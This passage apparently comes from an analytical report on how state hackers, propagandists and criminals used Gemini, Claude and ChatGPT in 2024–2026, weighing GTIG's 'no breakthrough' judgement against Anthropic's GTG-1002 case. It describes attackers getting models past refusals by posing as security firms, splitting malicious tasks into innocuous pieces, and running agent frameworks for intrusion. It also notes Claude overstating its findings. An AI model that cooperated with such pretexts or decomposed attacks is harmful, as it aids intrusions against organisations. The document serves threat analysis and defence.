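GTIG did not name the model that wrote the filler, so neither program is evidence that Russian hackers used Gemini. The report's summary attributes the programs to "suspected Russia-nexus threat actors", but the main text drops the word "suspected".

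According to Paganini, the group behind CANFAIL sent phishing messages to national and regional defence, military, government and energy organisations in Ukraine. It was also interested in drone manufacturers, nuclear research and humanitarian groups. Some of these targets resemble UNC6418's, but that isn't enough to show the two are the same group.

### Propaganda from Russia, China and Iran

Russian propagandists left a clearer trail in Gemini than Russian hackers. The table shows what GTIG found about information operations in 2024.

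| Country | Groups seen | Main uses of Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 8 | Rewriting articles in a chosen tone; making translations sound native; writing headlines and hashtags |
| Russia | 4 | Research on the war in Ukraine and on online services; translation; rewriting headlines; planning social media campaigns |
| China | 3 | Research on US and Taiwanese politics and on social media platforms; a few articles |

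Half of the Russian activity came from a group that GTIG calls KRYMSKYBRIDGE, which has links to a consulting firm that works with the Russian government. About 40% came from people associated with state-sponsored organisations that the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin controlled. GTIG also saw the people behind the Doppelganger campaign use Gemini. The US government says Russian contractors run that campaign on behalf of Russia's Presidential Administration.

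Propagandists may have less to hide than hackers. They intend to publish most of what they write, whereas a hacker who shows Google a piece of malware may no longer be able to use it. Propagandists also need a constant supply of text in foreign languages, which chatbots are good at producing.

In February 2026, GTIG reported that propagandists from China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were producing political satire and propaganda for the internet and for print, including posters. They asked Gemini for help with articles, other campaign material and code. GTIG saw no successful automation or breakthrough capability, and had not found the generated material in circulation.

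GTIG repeated most of this in May, almost word for word. The main changes were that some propagandists seemed to have become better at building tools for their work, and that more were using AI-generated narration on contentious political topics.

GTIG's failure to find the material gives little reason to think that it went unused. The propagandists may have thrown it away, but they may also have edited it so heavily that nobody could match it to the original, or used it where Google can't easily look. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026), a GTIG study of pro-Russian influence campaigns, notes that some of these campaigns use emails, text messages and messaging apps. A poster on a wall would be even harder to trace.

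In 2024, a pro-Russian operation called CopyCop ran websites that posed as American and European news outlets. Its operators carelessly left hidden data in some stories, showing that someone had told an AI model to rewrite genuine news articles with a particular political slant. GTIG did not say which model.

GTIG found another example on the open internet, again without linking it to Gemini. Operation Overload is a pro-Russian campaign that emerged after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and later expanded to other Russian aims. It has long produced fake videos that use the branding of real media organisations. In the videos GTIG described in May 2026, the makers took part of a genuine report featuring a journalist and added a montage with a false voiceover. The voice matched the journalist's so closely that GTIG suspected AI cloning.

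GTIG's caution is reasonable, since a skilled impersonator might achieve the same effect. If GTIG is right, cloning makes an old trick more convincing, because viewers who have just watched the real journalist speak have less reason to doubt the voice that follows. GTIG did not report how many people saw or believed the videos.

A "pro-Russian" campaign isn't necessarily run by the Russian state. Sadowski and Wahlstrom describe a mix of government bodies, contractors, volunteers and others, some of whom promote the Kremlin's views without instructions. Because they all respond to the same events, separate campaigns can look coordinated when they are not. The same problem arises with UNC6418, since unrelated groups may be interested in the same war.

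### Russian hackers in later reports

Sadowski and Wahlstrom wrote in June 2026 that pro-Russian propagandists were increasingly using AI for planning, research and content, but named no models. SC Media's news brief *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe, leveraging AI* (2026), published the next day, stated that Russian "cyber groups" were extensively using ChatGPT and Gemini to develop malware, set up infrastructure and write phishing lures.

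If this is correct, Russian use of Gemini had grown a great deal since 2024. But the brief names no group and gives no example, and it summarises an article in The Register about GTIG's study rather than the study itself, so the claim needs better evidence.

In August, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published *Distinct Clusters Target Individuals of Interest to Russia* (2026), a report on Russian phishing. Its summary describes attempts to take over accounts using malware, application-specific passwords and OAuth, which lets people give an app access to their account without sharing their password. The summary does not mention AI. Paganini (2026), in *Fake Conferences, OAuth and WhatsApp*, lists three suspected Russian clusters, UNC6293, UNC7005 and UNC5976, which target researchers, officials and defence staff in Europe and the United States. GTIG tracks them separately because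 their tools and methods differ, though their targets are similar.

By September, GTIG's John Hultquist was willing to assume that all threat actors were using AI "in some capacity" and had benefited from it, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. The assumption is sensible for anyone defending a network, since the tools are cheap and widely available, but it doesn't show whether a particular Russian group used Gemini or what that group gained.

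GTIG's September and November reports both cover other companies' tools as well as Gemini, so a Russian case in either might not involve Google's model. The November report describes an automated attack by Russian-speaking hackers on French websites. Otto writes that GTIG named no group or state and based the attribution on Russian-language comments in the code. Millions of people outside Russia speak Russian, including many criminals, and an AI model can write comments in whatever language its user prefers. The comments are therefore even weaker evidence of a state sponsor than UNC6418's choice of targets.

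Russian state hackers were active during the months the February report covers. *Russian cyber-espionage group used stolen cloud data to hack into organizations* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how Cold Relic, a group that US authorities link to Russia's Federal Security Service, broke into an American organisation in late 2025. The hackers took over an administrator's account, downloaded the staff directories and the entire cloud drive, and used the stolen data to help break into a second organisation. Hackers who can read an organisation's internal files and emails may have little need to use Gemini to find out who works there.

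## February 2026: how much did Gemini raise the groups' capabilities?

In its February 2026 report, the Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that language models "have become essential tools" for government-backed hackers, who use them to do technical research, choose targets and quickly write phishing messages. But the group had not yet seen state hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape".

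These judgements are compatible, because a tool can be essential to a group's work without letting it do anything new. GTIG also set a high bar for a breakthrough, since a group could become much better at spying without altering the whole threat landscape.

"Essential" is probably too strong, though. Losing an essential tool should hurt a group's work, and GTIG published no example of that. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement who tried to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused to help, but the user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. This was propaganda rather than hacking, and the operators may have turned to one of the Chinese models they ran themselves. GTIG's evidence fits a weaker claim, that some groups now use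 models routinely.

### Speed, volume, skill and new abilities

AI could help a hacking group do the same task faster, make more attempts, manage with less skilled people, or do something even skilled hackers couldn't do before. The examples in the table are invented.

| Effect | Example | Evidence in GTIG's February report |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A hacker fixes a faulty script in ten minutes instead of an hour | Likely from the kinds of request, but GTIG gave no times |
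| Volume | A group writes to 50 officials a month instead of 20 | GTIG wrote of "broader scale" but gave no numbers |
| Skill needed | A hacker who knows no Hebrew corresponds with an Israeli official | APT42's translations; probably APT41's questions about tools |
| New abilities | A group gets into a kind of system that had defeated everyone | None |

GTIG calls models essential because of the first three effects in the table, and by "breakthrough" it seems to mean mainly the last one.

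One of these effects can lead to another. A group that saves ten hours a week can use them to launch more attacks only if it has more targets, and a team ordered to watch five diplomats may not. A large enough rise in volume could also alter the threat landscape without any new technique. Suppose a ministry's security team can investigate 20 suspicious messages a day. If hackers go from sending 15 a day to 60, most of the messages go uninvestigated, even though each is as ordinary as before. GTIG would need figures on volume to rule out a breakthrough of this kind, and it published none.

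Gemini probably improves state hackers' skills less than other hackers'. GTIG's John Hultquist told CyberScoop that he expected AI to help smaller criminal groups more, on average, than state-sponsored ones. Governments can hire the programmers and translators that a criminal working alone may have to do without. APT42's requests for translation suggest that even state teams lack some skills, though their governments could also hire people to provide them.

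### Why faster tasks may barely speed up an attack

Suppose, for illustration, that a team spends 100 working hours on each phishing campaign, 40 of them reading, writing and fixing code. If a chatbot makes that work four times faster, the 40 hours shrink to 10. The other 60 hours, spent on things like setting up servers and searching stolen mailboxes, stay the same. The campaign now takes 70 hours, so the team works about 1.4 times as fast. In a year of 2,100 working hours, it could run 30 campaigns instead of 21.

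In general, if AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job speeds up by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here 1 − p is the time spent on work that AI doesn't speed up, and p/s is the time spent on the rest after AI makes it s times faster. Engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component will speed up a computer.

| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI is 4 times faster | AI is 10 times faster | AI takes no time at all |
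|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 40% | 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 3.1 times | 5.3 times | 10 times |

A team that can hand over only 40% of its work can't double its speed, however good the model becomes. It gains much more from handing over a larger share than from a better model, which is a reason to pay attention to AI agents that can take over whole sequences of steps. The hackers in GTIG's February cases mostly seem to have typed questions and used the answers themselves, which keeps the share of work handed over, p, fairly low.

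The formula leaves out quality, though a well-written email may fool more people than a clumsy one, however long each took to write. It also leaves out the days spent waiting for a target to reply and the time spent checking a model's work for mistakes.

### The argument for "no breakthrough"

GTIG did not lay out its reasoning in steps, but its evidence suggests three reasons for concluding that Gemini had not given any group a breakthrough capability: the hackers asked for ordinary things, Gemini refused the more dangerous requests, and no new kind of attack appeared.

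The requests were ordinary. GTIG could read the prompts, and people were already translating emails, explaining open-source tools and sorting lists of possible software flaws before chatbots. But many such requests together may still add up to an extraordinary attack. Three months before GTIG's report, Anthropic had described an attack that appeared to work this way.

### A campaign run largely by Claude

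In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its model, Claude, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

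The hackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A human operator entered a target, and the framework divided the attack into small technical jobs for several copies of Claude. The copies used standard open-source security tools to map the target's network, look for flaws and test whether they could be exploited. The framework collected the results and selected the next job, so an operation could stop and resume days later. The hackers got Claude to cooperate by pretending to work for legitimate security firms.

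People still made the main decisions. They approved the move from scanning to breaking in, the use of stolen login details and the final choice of what to steal. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. When Claude went through a stolen database, it worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Claude's hours cost the hackers no labour, so in terms of human effort this is close to the last column of the table above. If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, one person can do what would otherwise take five to ten. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave a similar figure in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, saying that the campaign would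 have needed a team of about ten. (The article also says that the hackers breached at least 30 organisations, which is the number Anthropic says they targeted.)

The two estimates agree, but both come from Anthropic. They also seem to leave out the work of building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part. That work is easier to justify when it is spread over 30 targets than when it serves only one, so the method suits a group with many targets.

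Claude also often overstated its findings, and sometimes reported login details that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which reduced the time they saved. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

#### What the critics doubted

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as server addresses, that other organisations can use to check whether the same hackers have attacked them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs. Beaumont also said that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them.

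The missing indicators made the report less useful to defenders and harder to verify, but they have little bearing on how much of the work Claude did. Anthropic agreed with Beaumont about the techniques, writing that the group relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source tools. It thought this made the method more worrying because others could copy it.

Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, also doubted that the hackers could have got Claude to work so reliably. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025), he suggested that Claude's false reports might explain why so few of the break-ins succeeded. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group similarly refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else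 can".

But the model Anthropic described failed against most of its targets and needed supervision. Its success rate is hard to judge without knowing how human hackers would have done against the same organisations. If "a handful" means four or five, the group got into about one in seven. A spy agency might be quite happy with that rate when each attempt takes so little of an operator's time.

Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked the better question of what AI had really accelerated and what standard tools could have done anyway. Security testers have had automated scanners for decades, and a group that could build this framework could surely have scripted much of the scanning.

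Anthropic later published a partial answer. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Claude found login credentials inside one victim's network, used them to move through the company's cloud systems and changed its approach when it encountered unexpected systems. It then prepared tens of thousands of internal records for theft. An ordinary scanner can't do most of this. But the account is Anthropic's description of its own logs, and nobody has compared it with what the same hackers could do without Claude.

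Some of the criticism was about Anthropic's motives. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the case that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that hope to shape regulation in their own favour. Anthropic may well benefit if people think powerful models need strict rules. But it had to admit that spies had used its product to break into government agencies, and Meta had its own interest in avoiding such rules.

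Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it strange that Chinese state hackers would use an American company's model when that company was likely to catch them, and suggested that they wanted people to notice. They may instead have wanted the best model they could get and expected to avoid being caught for longer than they did.

#### Whether the case contradicts GTIG

The Anthropic case weakens the premise about ordinary requests. Anthropic wrote that each small job looked legitimate in isolation, so someone reviewing the requests one at a time might have seen little cause for concern. Guru and colleagues gave the group the maximum risk score because of how it had chained its techniques together. Its count of 30 techniques was similar to those of dozens of medium-risk users.

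But Google would probably have noticed an operation on that scale. At its peak, the group's framework made several requests per second, whereas GTIG said the heaviest user among its Chinese groups turned to Gemini several days a week. GTIG was very likely right that its February cases were of a different kind.

It's harder to decide whether Anthropic's case was a breakthrough, because the hackers gained a lot of volume and speed but used no new technique. They also needed plenty of skill to build the framework, although Anthropic expected less experienced groups to manage similar attacks in time. China can assign ten people to a campaign, so doing the same work with one would save staff, while a small criminal gang could use the same gain to attack ten companies instead of one.

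Anthropic called the campaign "a fundamental shift" in how advanced hackers use AI. Three months later, GTIG wrote that it had seen nothing that fundamentally altered the threat landscape. The companies may not have disagreed about any fact, since GTIG was reporting what it had observed itself. However, after explaining what AI agents are, GTIG mentioned AutoGPT, a tool advertised as a way to create them, and wrote that it had not seen "these capabilities being used in the wild". There is no conflict if GTIG meant only AutoGPT, but if it meant agents in general, it left out the campaign Anthropic had described, which was the best-known case.

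Six days later, Hultquist (2026) was less reserved in the newsletter *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, counting hackers' experiments with agents among "the most concerning developments" and writing that APT31 was using such capabilities to automate reconnaissance and scale up its operations. The report had called this an "interest" in agents and given one example of APT31's requests.

### What refusals can and can't show

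Gemini's refusals support GTIG's judgement less than they seem to, because a hacker who can't get a complete tool may be able to get its parts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a Russian-speaking developer, apparently connected to criminal groups, who asked ChatGPT directly for malware and was refused. The developer then asked for components, including code for extracting passwords saved in a browser, and probably put them together elsewhere. OpenAI reported that its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" but supplied these components.

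A user has to know which pieces to ask for and how to fit them together, so refusals do more to stop beginners than experts. Many of this developer's prompts required deep knowledge of Windows. Most of the groups in GTIG's report are experienced, so they are among those refusals hinder least.

Getting good answers doesn't make a group good at its work, either. The Chinese-language hackers who used ChatGPT to polish phishing emails also discussed several fine points of encryption with it, but then protected their own malware's messages with one simple key that never changed, which is a beginner's mistake. OpenAI judged them technically competent but unsophisticated.

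OpenAI reached much the same conclusion four months before GTIG did. It found no new tactics and no "novel offensive capabilities" in its hacking cases. The benefits it saw were fewer language errors, quicker routine code and faster fixes when something failed. Its principal investigator, Ben Nimmo, also told Axios that most of the misuse improved existing tactics (*Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks*, 2025).

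OpenAI was also clearer than GTIG about its standard. In the case of the Russian-speaking developer, it asked whether ChatGPT had provided anything that the user "could not otherwise have obtained from multiple publicly available resources". That is a strict test, because it doesn't count help that makes publicly available information easier to learn or use.

OpenAI's next reports add little about break-ins. The February 2026 report covers scams, influence operations and a set of probably Chinese accounts that gathered information about Americans and drafted emails to officials and policy analysts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), from June, is also about propaganda. The February report does include a useful comparison of AI-written social media posts. Some got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none,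 and OpenAI thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the use of AI.

### What GTIG's evidence leaves out

GTIG wrote that no new kind of attack had appeared, and nothing in its February cases suggests otherwise. How reliable that conclusion is depends on how much GTIG could see and how it would have recognised a breakthrough.

#### Numbers

GTIG did not say how many prompts or accounts the state groups used, although it could count prompts, since it reported that one attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning involved more than 100,000. It may have had a good reason to withhold those figures, because a group that knew how many of its accounts Google had found could work out how many Google had missed. But without them, nobody outside Google can tell whether UNC795 was typical or whether use was growing.

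Guru and colleagues give an example of such figures. They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing accounts with enough detail to classify. About two thirds had used Claude to develop malware, but only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a network. GTIG's published cases also mostly involve preparation.

Anthropic's figures also show a change, with the share of accounts at medium risk or above rising from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The company scores each account from 0 to 100 for the user's skill and intent, how much the model could help, and the actual or possible harm. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rise may come from better detection. Anthropic also devised the score itself, and Claude grades users' technical skill. The accounts belong to hackers of all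 kinds, not just state groups. Still, GTIG's separate case studies would be a poor way to detect a similar rise on Gemini, if there was one.

#### A comparison without AI

GTIG had begun to see links between Gemini and real campaigns, especially in the case of UNC6418. These links suggest that the hackers were doing more than experimenting with a chatbot, but they are little help in estimating how much Gemini raised the groups' capabilities. GTIG could not observe what the groups would have achieved without Gemini, and without that comparison it is hard to support a strong claim that the effect was large or small.

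#### One company's view

Google has detailed records only of Gemini's use, and hackers move between models. OpenAI found that propagandists Anthropic had exposed were the same people OpenAI had disrupted a year earlier under another name. If a group uses one model to research a target, another to write the email and a third to fix the malware, each company will see only a modest request.

Other companies' reports fill some of this gap. OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds since February 2024 and saw mostly the same pattern as Google, but Anthropic found a clear exception. So the pattern seems real, but hackers could have made a breakthrough elsewhere without making one on Gemini. They can also run open models privately, and these catch up with the leading models within four to eight months, according to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

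The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic (2026) wrote that the cases in its September report were "the most notable and novel" it had found, rather than typical misuse. If GTIG chose the same way, even its most striking cases from late 2025 were fairly ordinary, which would strengthen its judgement. But GTIG may have held back the most serious cases to protect victims or an investigation.

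#### A test for a breakthrough

GTIG never said what would count as a breakthrough, so it could always describe the next advance as more of the same, or announce a turning point when little had changed. Reasonable people can disagree, for example, about whether the tenfold saving in labour in Anthropic's case was a breakthrough.

GTIG's judgement would have been easier to check if it had named a few measurable signs to look for, such as a state group getting into a kind of target it had previously failed to breach, one operator running dozens of intrusions at once, or a group regularly exploiting flaws within hours of their publication. GTG-1002 arguably showed the second sign. As far as GTIG's descriptions show, no state group in its February report showed any of them.

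#### Google's interests

Google has an interest in Gemini's reputation, but it also sells security services, which worried customers are more likely to buy. Hultquist's newsletter warned of a serious challenge for companies, then mentioned Big Sleep and CodeMender, Google's AI agent for repairing software flaws.

These interests pull in opposite directions, but they don't necessarily cancel out. A company with both might well say that hackers everywhere are using AI, that its own model gave them nothing decisive and that its tools can help. Google said roughly this, and it could be true. The better reason to take GTIG's judgement seriously is that OpenAI reached a similar one from its own records, although OpenAI also has the first of these interests.

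Hultquist did not present the judgement as a limit on what the groups could achieve with AI. According to CyberScoop, he thought many countries were still experimenting to find out where AI helped more than it hindered. "Nobody's got everything completely worked out," he said. This explains the lack of a breakthrough quite well, but it also means the groups might get more out of AI in the following year.

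### Testing hackers with and without AI

Researchers use the word uplift for the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would achieve without it. They can measure it by giving people hacking tasks and letting only some of the people use a model.

Meta ran a simpler version for *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the paper that introduced its Llama 3 models. Sixty-two employees, half of them experienced in attacking computer systems, attempted one hacking challenge with internet access, then another of similar difficulty with both internet access and the largest Llama 3 model. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model.

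Internet access is a sensible baseline, because state hackers have it too. But everyone used the model on the second challenge, so a small difference in difficulty between the two challenges could have hidden a benefit. The model also dates from 2024, and a chatbot that answers questions helps people much less than an agent that can run the tools for them.

Models have since become better at working alone. The UK AI Security Institute found that the cybersecurity tasks models could complete without human direction grew from under ten minutes long in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. This raises the formula's p, the share of the work that a team can hand over. But task length doesn't measure uplift, since an experienced hacker may gain nothing from a model that does what the hacker's scripts already do.

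Even a very good experiment would only partly show how much Gemini helps state groups, because volunteers work for a few hours on an artificial network, while APT42 has months, colleagues, a budget and a list of people it already knows a lot about. Its main obstacle may be something no laboratory exercise includes, such as getting one cautious official to reply.

### The British forecast

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had considered the same question using a wider range of sources, including classified intelligence. Its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, predicted that AI would increase the number and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors". This is close to GTIG's judgement, and the NCSC, unlike Google, doesn't sell chatbots or security software.

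The NCSC thought only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. It expected novice criminals to improve too, but "from a low base". Hultquist thought AI would help small criminal groups most. Both could be right if beginners improve most relative to where they started but states still end up with the strongest capabilities.

The NCSC expected the most significant development to come from AI that helps find and exploit software flaws. Attackers were already exploiting some flaws within days of their disclosure, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten that time further. Among GTIG's February cases, APT31's test plans and UNC795's code auditor come closest to this kind of work. The emails and translations that take up more of GTIG's report matter less by that standard.

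The NCSC also judged it "unlikely" that anyone would develop fully automated advanced attacks by 2027. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25 to 35%. GTG-1002 did not contradict the forecast, because it relied on human approvals. The automated attack on French websites that GTIG reported in November 2026 may contradict it, depending partly on what counts as advanced.

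The NCSC warned in its introduction that "technical surprise is likely." In May 2026, three months after GTIG's judgement, Google said it had disrupted a criminal group's attempt to use AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw in another company's product. Hultquist told O'Brien (2026) of the Associated Press that experts had been warning of such a moment for years.

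## May 2026: vulnerability research, concealment and continued access to models

The Google Threat Intelligence Group published its next update on 11 May 2026, three months after writing that it had seen no breakthrough among state hackers. It described Chinese and North Korean groups using AI to look for software flaws and Chinese groups using it to hide where their attacks came from. It also explained how some groups keep their access to commercial models. The case that got the most attention involved criminals who had an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before the software's maker has a fix.

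### Looking for flaws

UNC2814, a suspected Chinese espionage group, posed as a security expert to get Gemini's help finding flaws in the firmware (built-in software) of TP-Link routers and in programs that use the Odette File Transfer Protocol, a standard for exchanging business documents common in the car industry. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) says that the group wanted flaws that would let it run commands on a device without logging in. Such flaws are especially valuable because hackers can use them without first stealing a password or tricking an employee.

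Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Exposing the Undercurrent* (2026) counts 53 confirmed UNC2814 victims in 42 countries by 18 February, mainly telecommunications companies and government bodies, and attributes these breaches to about a decade of concentrated effort. The group had often broken in through web servers and devices at the edge of a network, so research on routers fits its habits. GTIG did not say whether Gemini found any flaws, or whether UNC2814 asked its questions before or after Google and its partners took down the group's servers in February. If it asked afterwards, it may have been looking for new ways in to replace those it had lost.

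Other hackers tried to make a model better at this work by giving it examples. They experimented with an add-on for Anthropic's Claude Code that contains material from over 85,000 real flaws reported to the Chinese platform WooYun between 2010 and 2016. The model can draw on these examples when it examines a new program, but they don't change the model itself. The old flaws may still be relevant because programmers keep making the same kinds of mistake. GTIG did not report whether the add-on helped.

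North Korea's APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly known flaws and check proofs of concept. A person who spent two hours reading about each flaw and checking the code would need about a working year to find out which of 1,000 published flaws a group could use. A program that sent a model the same questions about every flaw could finish in days.

GTIG wrote that this gave APT45 a stronger collection of exploits that "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance". That goes further than anything GTIG had written about a state group in February, because it implies that APT45 could not realistically have done the work by hand. But GTIG did not say how many of the exploits worked or whether the group had used any of them. A model can read an exploit and predict whether it will work, but confirming this requires running it. GTIG saw hackers trying out AI agents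 on deliberately vulnerable test systems, which would provide such a check, but it did not say that APT45 was among them.

### Agents aimed at two Asian companies

In May, GTIG reported that a suspected Chinese group had used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. In February, it had written that it had not seen the agent capabilities advertised for AutoGPT in real use.

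The hackers combined Hexstrike, the security-testing tool from one of APT31's cover stories, with a memory system that recorded what the agent had learned about the target's systems and how they were connected. This record helps because a model can lose track of earlier results during a long scan. For example, an agent can find a forgotten test website, record it and choose a suitable program to examine it without waiting for a person to read the results. The hackers also used a second tool in which several agents look for flaws and then test whether they are real.

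GTIG described the agents scouting and checking for flaws, but did not report that the hackers got into either company. The case is therefore narrower than the campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which Claude also moved through victims' networks and sorted stolen data. It's unclear how much the hackers supervised the agents. SiliconANGLE reported that the agents worked "with minimal human oversight", but GTIG said only that the combination of tools suggested a move towards systems that could work that way.

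### APT27's relay network

The Chinese group APT27 used Gemini to speed up developing software for managing many devices. GTIG thinks the devices probably formed an operational relay box network, which hackers use to hide where they are connecting from.

*Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), an advisory from Britain's NCSC and partners including the FBI, explains how these networks usually work. The hackers connect to an entry point, often a rented server. Their traffic then passes through several hijacked devices, mostly routers in homes and small offices, and leaves through one that is usually in the same region as the target. A ministry in The Hague, for example, might see only a visitor using a home connection in Utrecht.

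If the ministry blocked that address, the hackers would route their traffic through another device. One network, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000 devices in 2024. The NCSC believes most China-linked groups now use such networks and that several groups may share one. An address that investigators have seen before may therefore not identify who is behind an attack. Some networks also have legitimate customers. Mandiant warned in May 2024 that the networks make attacks harder to attribute, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Rely on Covert Proxy Networks to Evade Detection*.

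GTIG based its interpretation of APT27's software on two details. The software could send traffic through up to three devices in a row, whereas an ordinary virtual private network (VPN) typically uses one. The software also listed mobile Wi-Fi units and routers as device types. GTIG took this to mean that the network used 4G or 5G SIM cards, which would make the hackers' traffic look like ordinary subscribers' traffic.

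Neither detail is conclusive, since a privacy service might also want several relays and a legitimate company might manage a fleet of mobile routers. The evidence is stronger because GTIG had linked the work to a known espionage group with an obvious use for a relay network. GTIG did not say whether the network was running or how many devices it had. Any competent programmer could write management software like this, so Gemini probably helped mainly by saving time. GTIG grouped the case with CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, the programs padded with AI-written filler, as examples of AI helping hackers avoid detection.

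### The criminals' zero-day

GTIG found the zero-day exploit while analysing code from a group of well-known cybercriminals who were planning to attack many organisations at once. The Next Web quotes Google as saying the group had "a strong record of high-profile incidents and mass exploitation". The exploit was a script for bypassing two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing systems through a web page. The attackers still needed a valid username and password to get in.

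The tool worked as written, but the programmer had included an exception based on a mistaken assumption about what it could trust. GTIG did not publish the details, but the mistake was like telling an office guard to check everyone's pass except those of people arriving from the car park, on the assumption that the car park would always be locked.

Automated tools are bad at finding this kind of flaw. Fuzzers feed a program large amounts of strange input until something crashes, but this flaw wouldn't cause a crash. Static analysis tools scan code, without running it, for known dangerous patterns, such as text from a user going straight into a database. An exception to a login rule may not match any of those patterns.

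Finding the flaw requires working out what the programmer wanted the login check to achieve, then noticing that the exception defeats it. Language models can do this because they read code together with its comments and function names, which often show what the programmer intended. A careful human reviewer could find the same flaw, but few people have time to read all the code of every open-source tool. GTIG added that models still struggle with the complicated permission rules in large companies' software.

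#### Did AI find the flaw?

GTIG had "high confidence" that the criminals had used a model to help discover the flaw and turn it into an exploit. It based this on the script, which had long explanatory notes, detailed help menus, tidy, textbook-style formatting and a severity score for the flaw that the model had apparently made up. Criminals writing a tool for themselves have little reason to include any of this.

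These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that it found the flaw. A person could have noticed the exception and asked a model to write the code. GTIG may have had other evidence, but it did not mention any. Models are good at finding this kind of flaw, so it is plausible that one found it.

Accounts also differ on what stopped the attack. *‘It’s here’* (O'Brien, 2026) reports Google's statement that it had disrupted the operation before any damage, and The Decoder's headline, *Google says it stopped a mass cyberattack*, is just as definite. But in its own summary, GTIG said only that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use, and SiliconANGLE reports that the criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit had probably interfered too. The tool's maker has since released a fix.

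GTIG did not believe the criminals had used Gemini. Google told O'Brien that the model was most likely not Anthropic's Claude Mythos either, and that Google had no evidence linking the criminals to a hostile government. The case therefore doesn't contradict GTIG's February judgement about state groups, but it shows why that judgement couldn't be extended to hackers in general or to models Google doesn't run.

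GTIG's John Hultquist argued that criminals are among those with the most to gain from AI's speed, because they are racing to steal data or install ransomware before defenders can stop them. He also told SiliconANGLE that for every zero-day GTIG could trace to AI, "there are probably many more out there". This is a guess about unseen cases, but a reasonable one, since GTIG recognised this zero-day from clues that more careful criminals could have deleted.

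Figures on publicly known flaws are less alarming. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* reports that the security company VulnCheck found AI-discovered flaws no more or less likely than others to be exploited in the first half of 2026. Many of the AI-discovered flaws came from defenders' own projects, however, so the analysis is weak evidence about flaws that attackers find and keep secret. More flaws could also lead to more attacks even if hackers exploit the same share of them. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

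### How industrial was it?

In the summary of its May report, GTIG described a move from early experiments to the "industrial-scale application of generative models". Later in the report, it wrote that hackers most often use language models as "standard users" do, for research and troubleshooting. The table summarizes what GTIG published about the main hacking cases.

| Case | Model | Evidence of scale | Result GTIG reported |
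|---|---|---|---|
| UNC2814's search for flaws | Gemini | None given | None |
| APT27's relay software | Gemini | None given | Faster development |
| APT45's checks on known flaws | Not named | Thousands of prompts | A stronger collection of exploits |
| Agents used against two Asian companies | Not named | Automated scouting and testing of two targets | No break-in reported |
| Criminals' zero-day | Not named; probably not Gemini | A planned mass attack | An exploit, perhaps never used |

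APT45 is the only state group in the table whose activity GTIG described as high-volume. Its thousands of prompts would be a lot for a person to type, but a software company's automated systems could easily send as many in an hour. The agents were automated, but GTIG reported their use against only two targets. In the two cases that definitely involved Gemini, the groups could have been using it much as UNC795 and APT41 had in late 2025.

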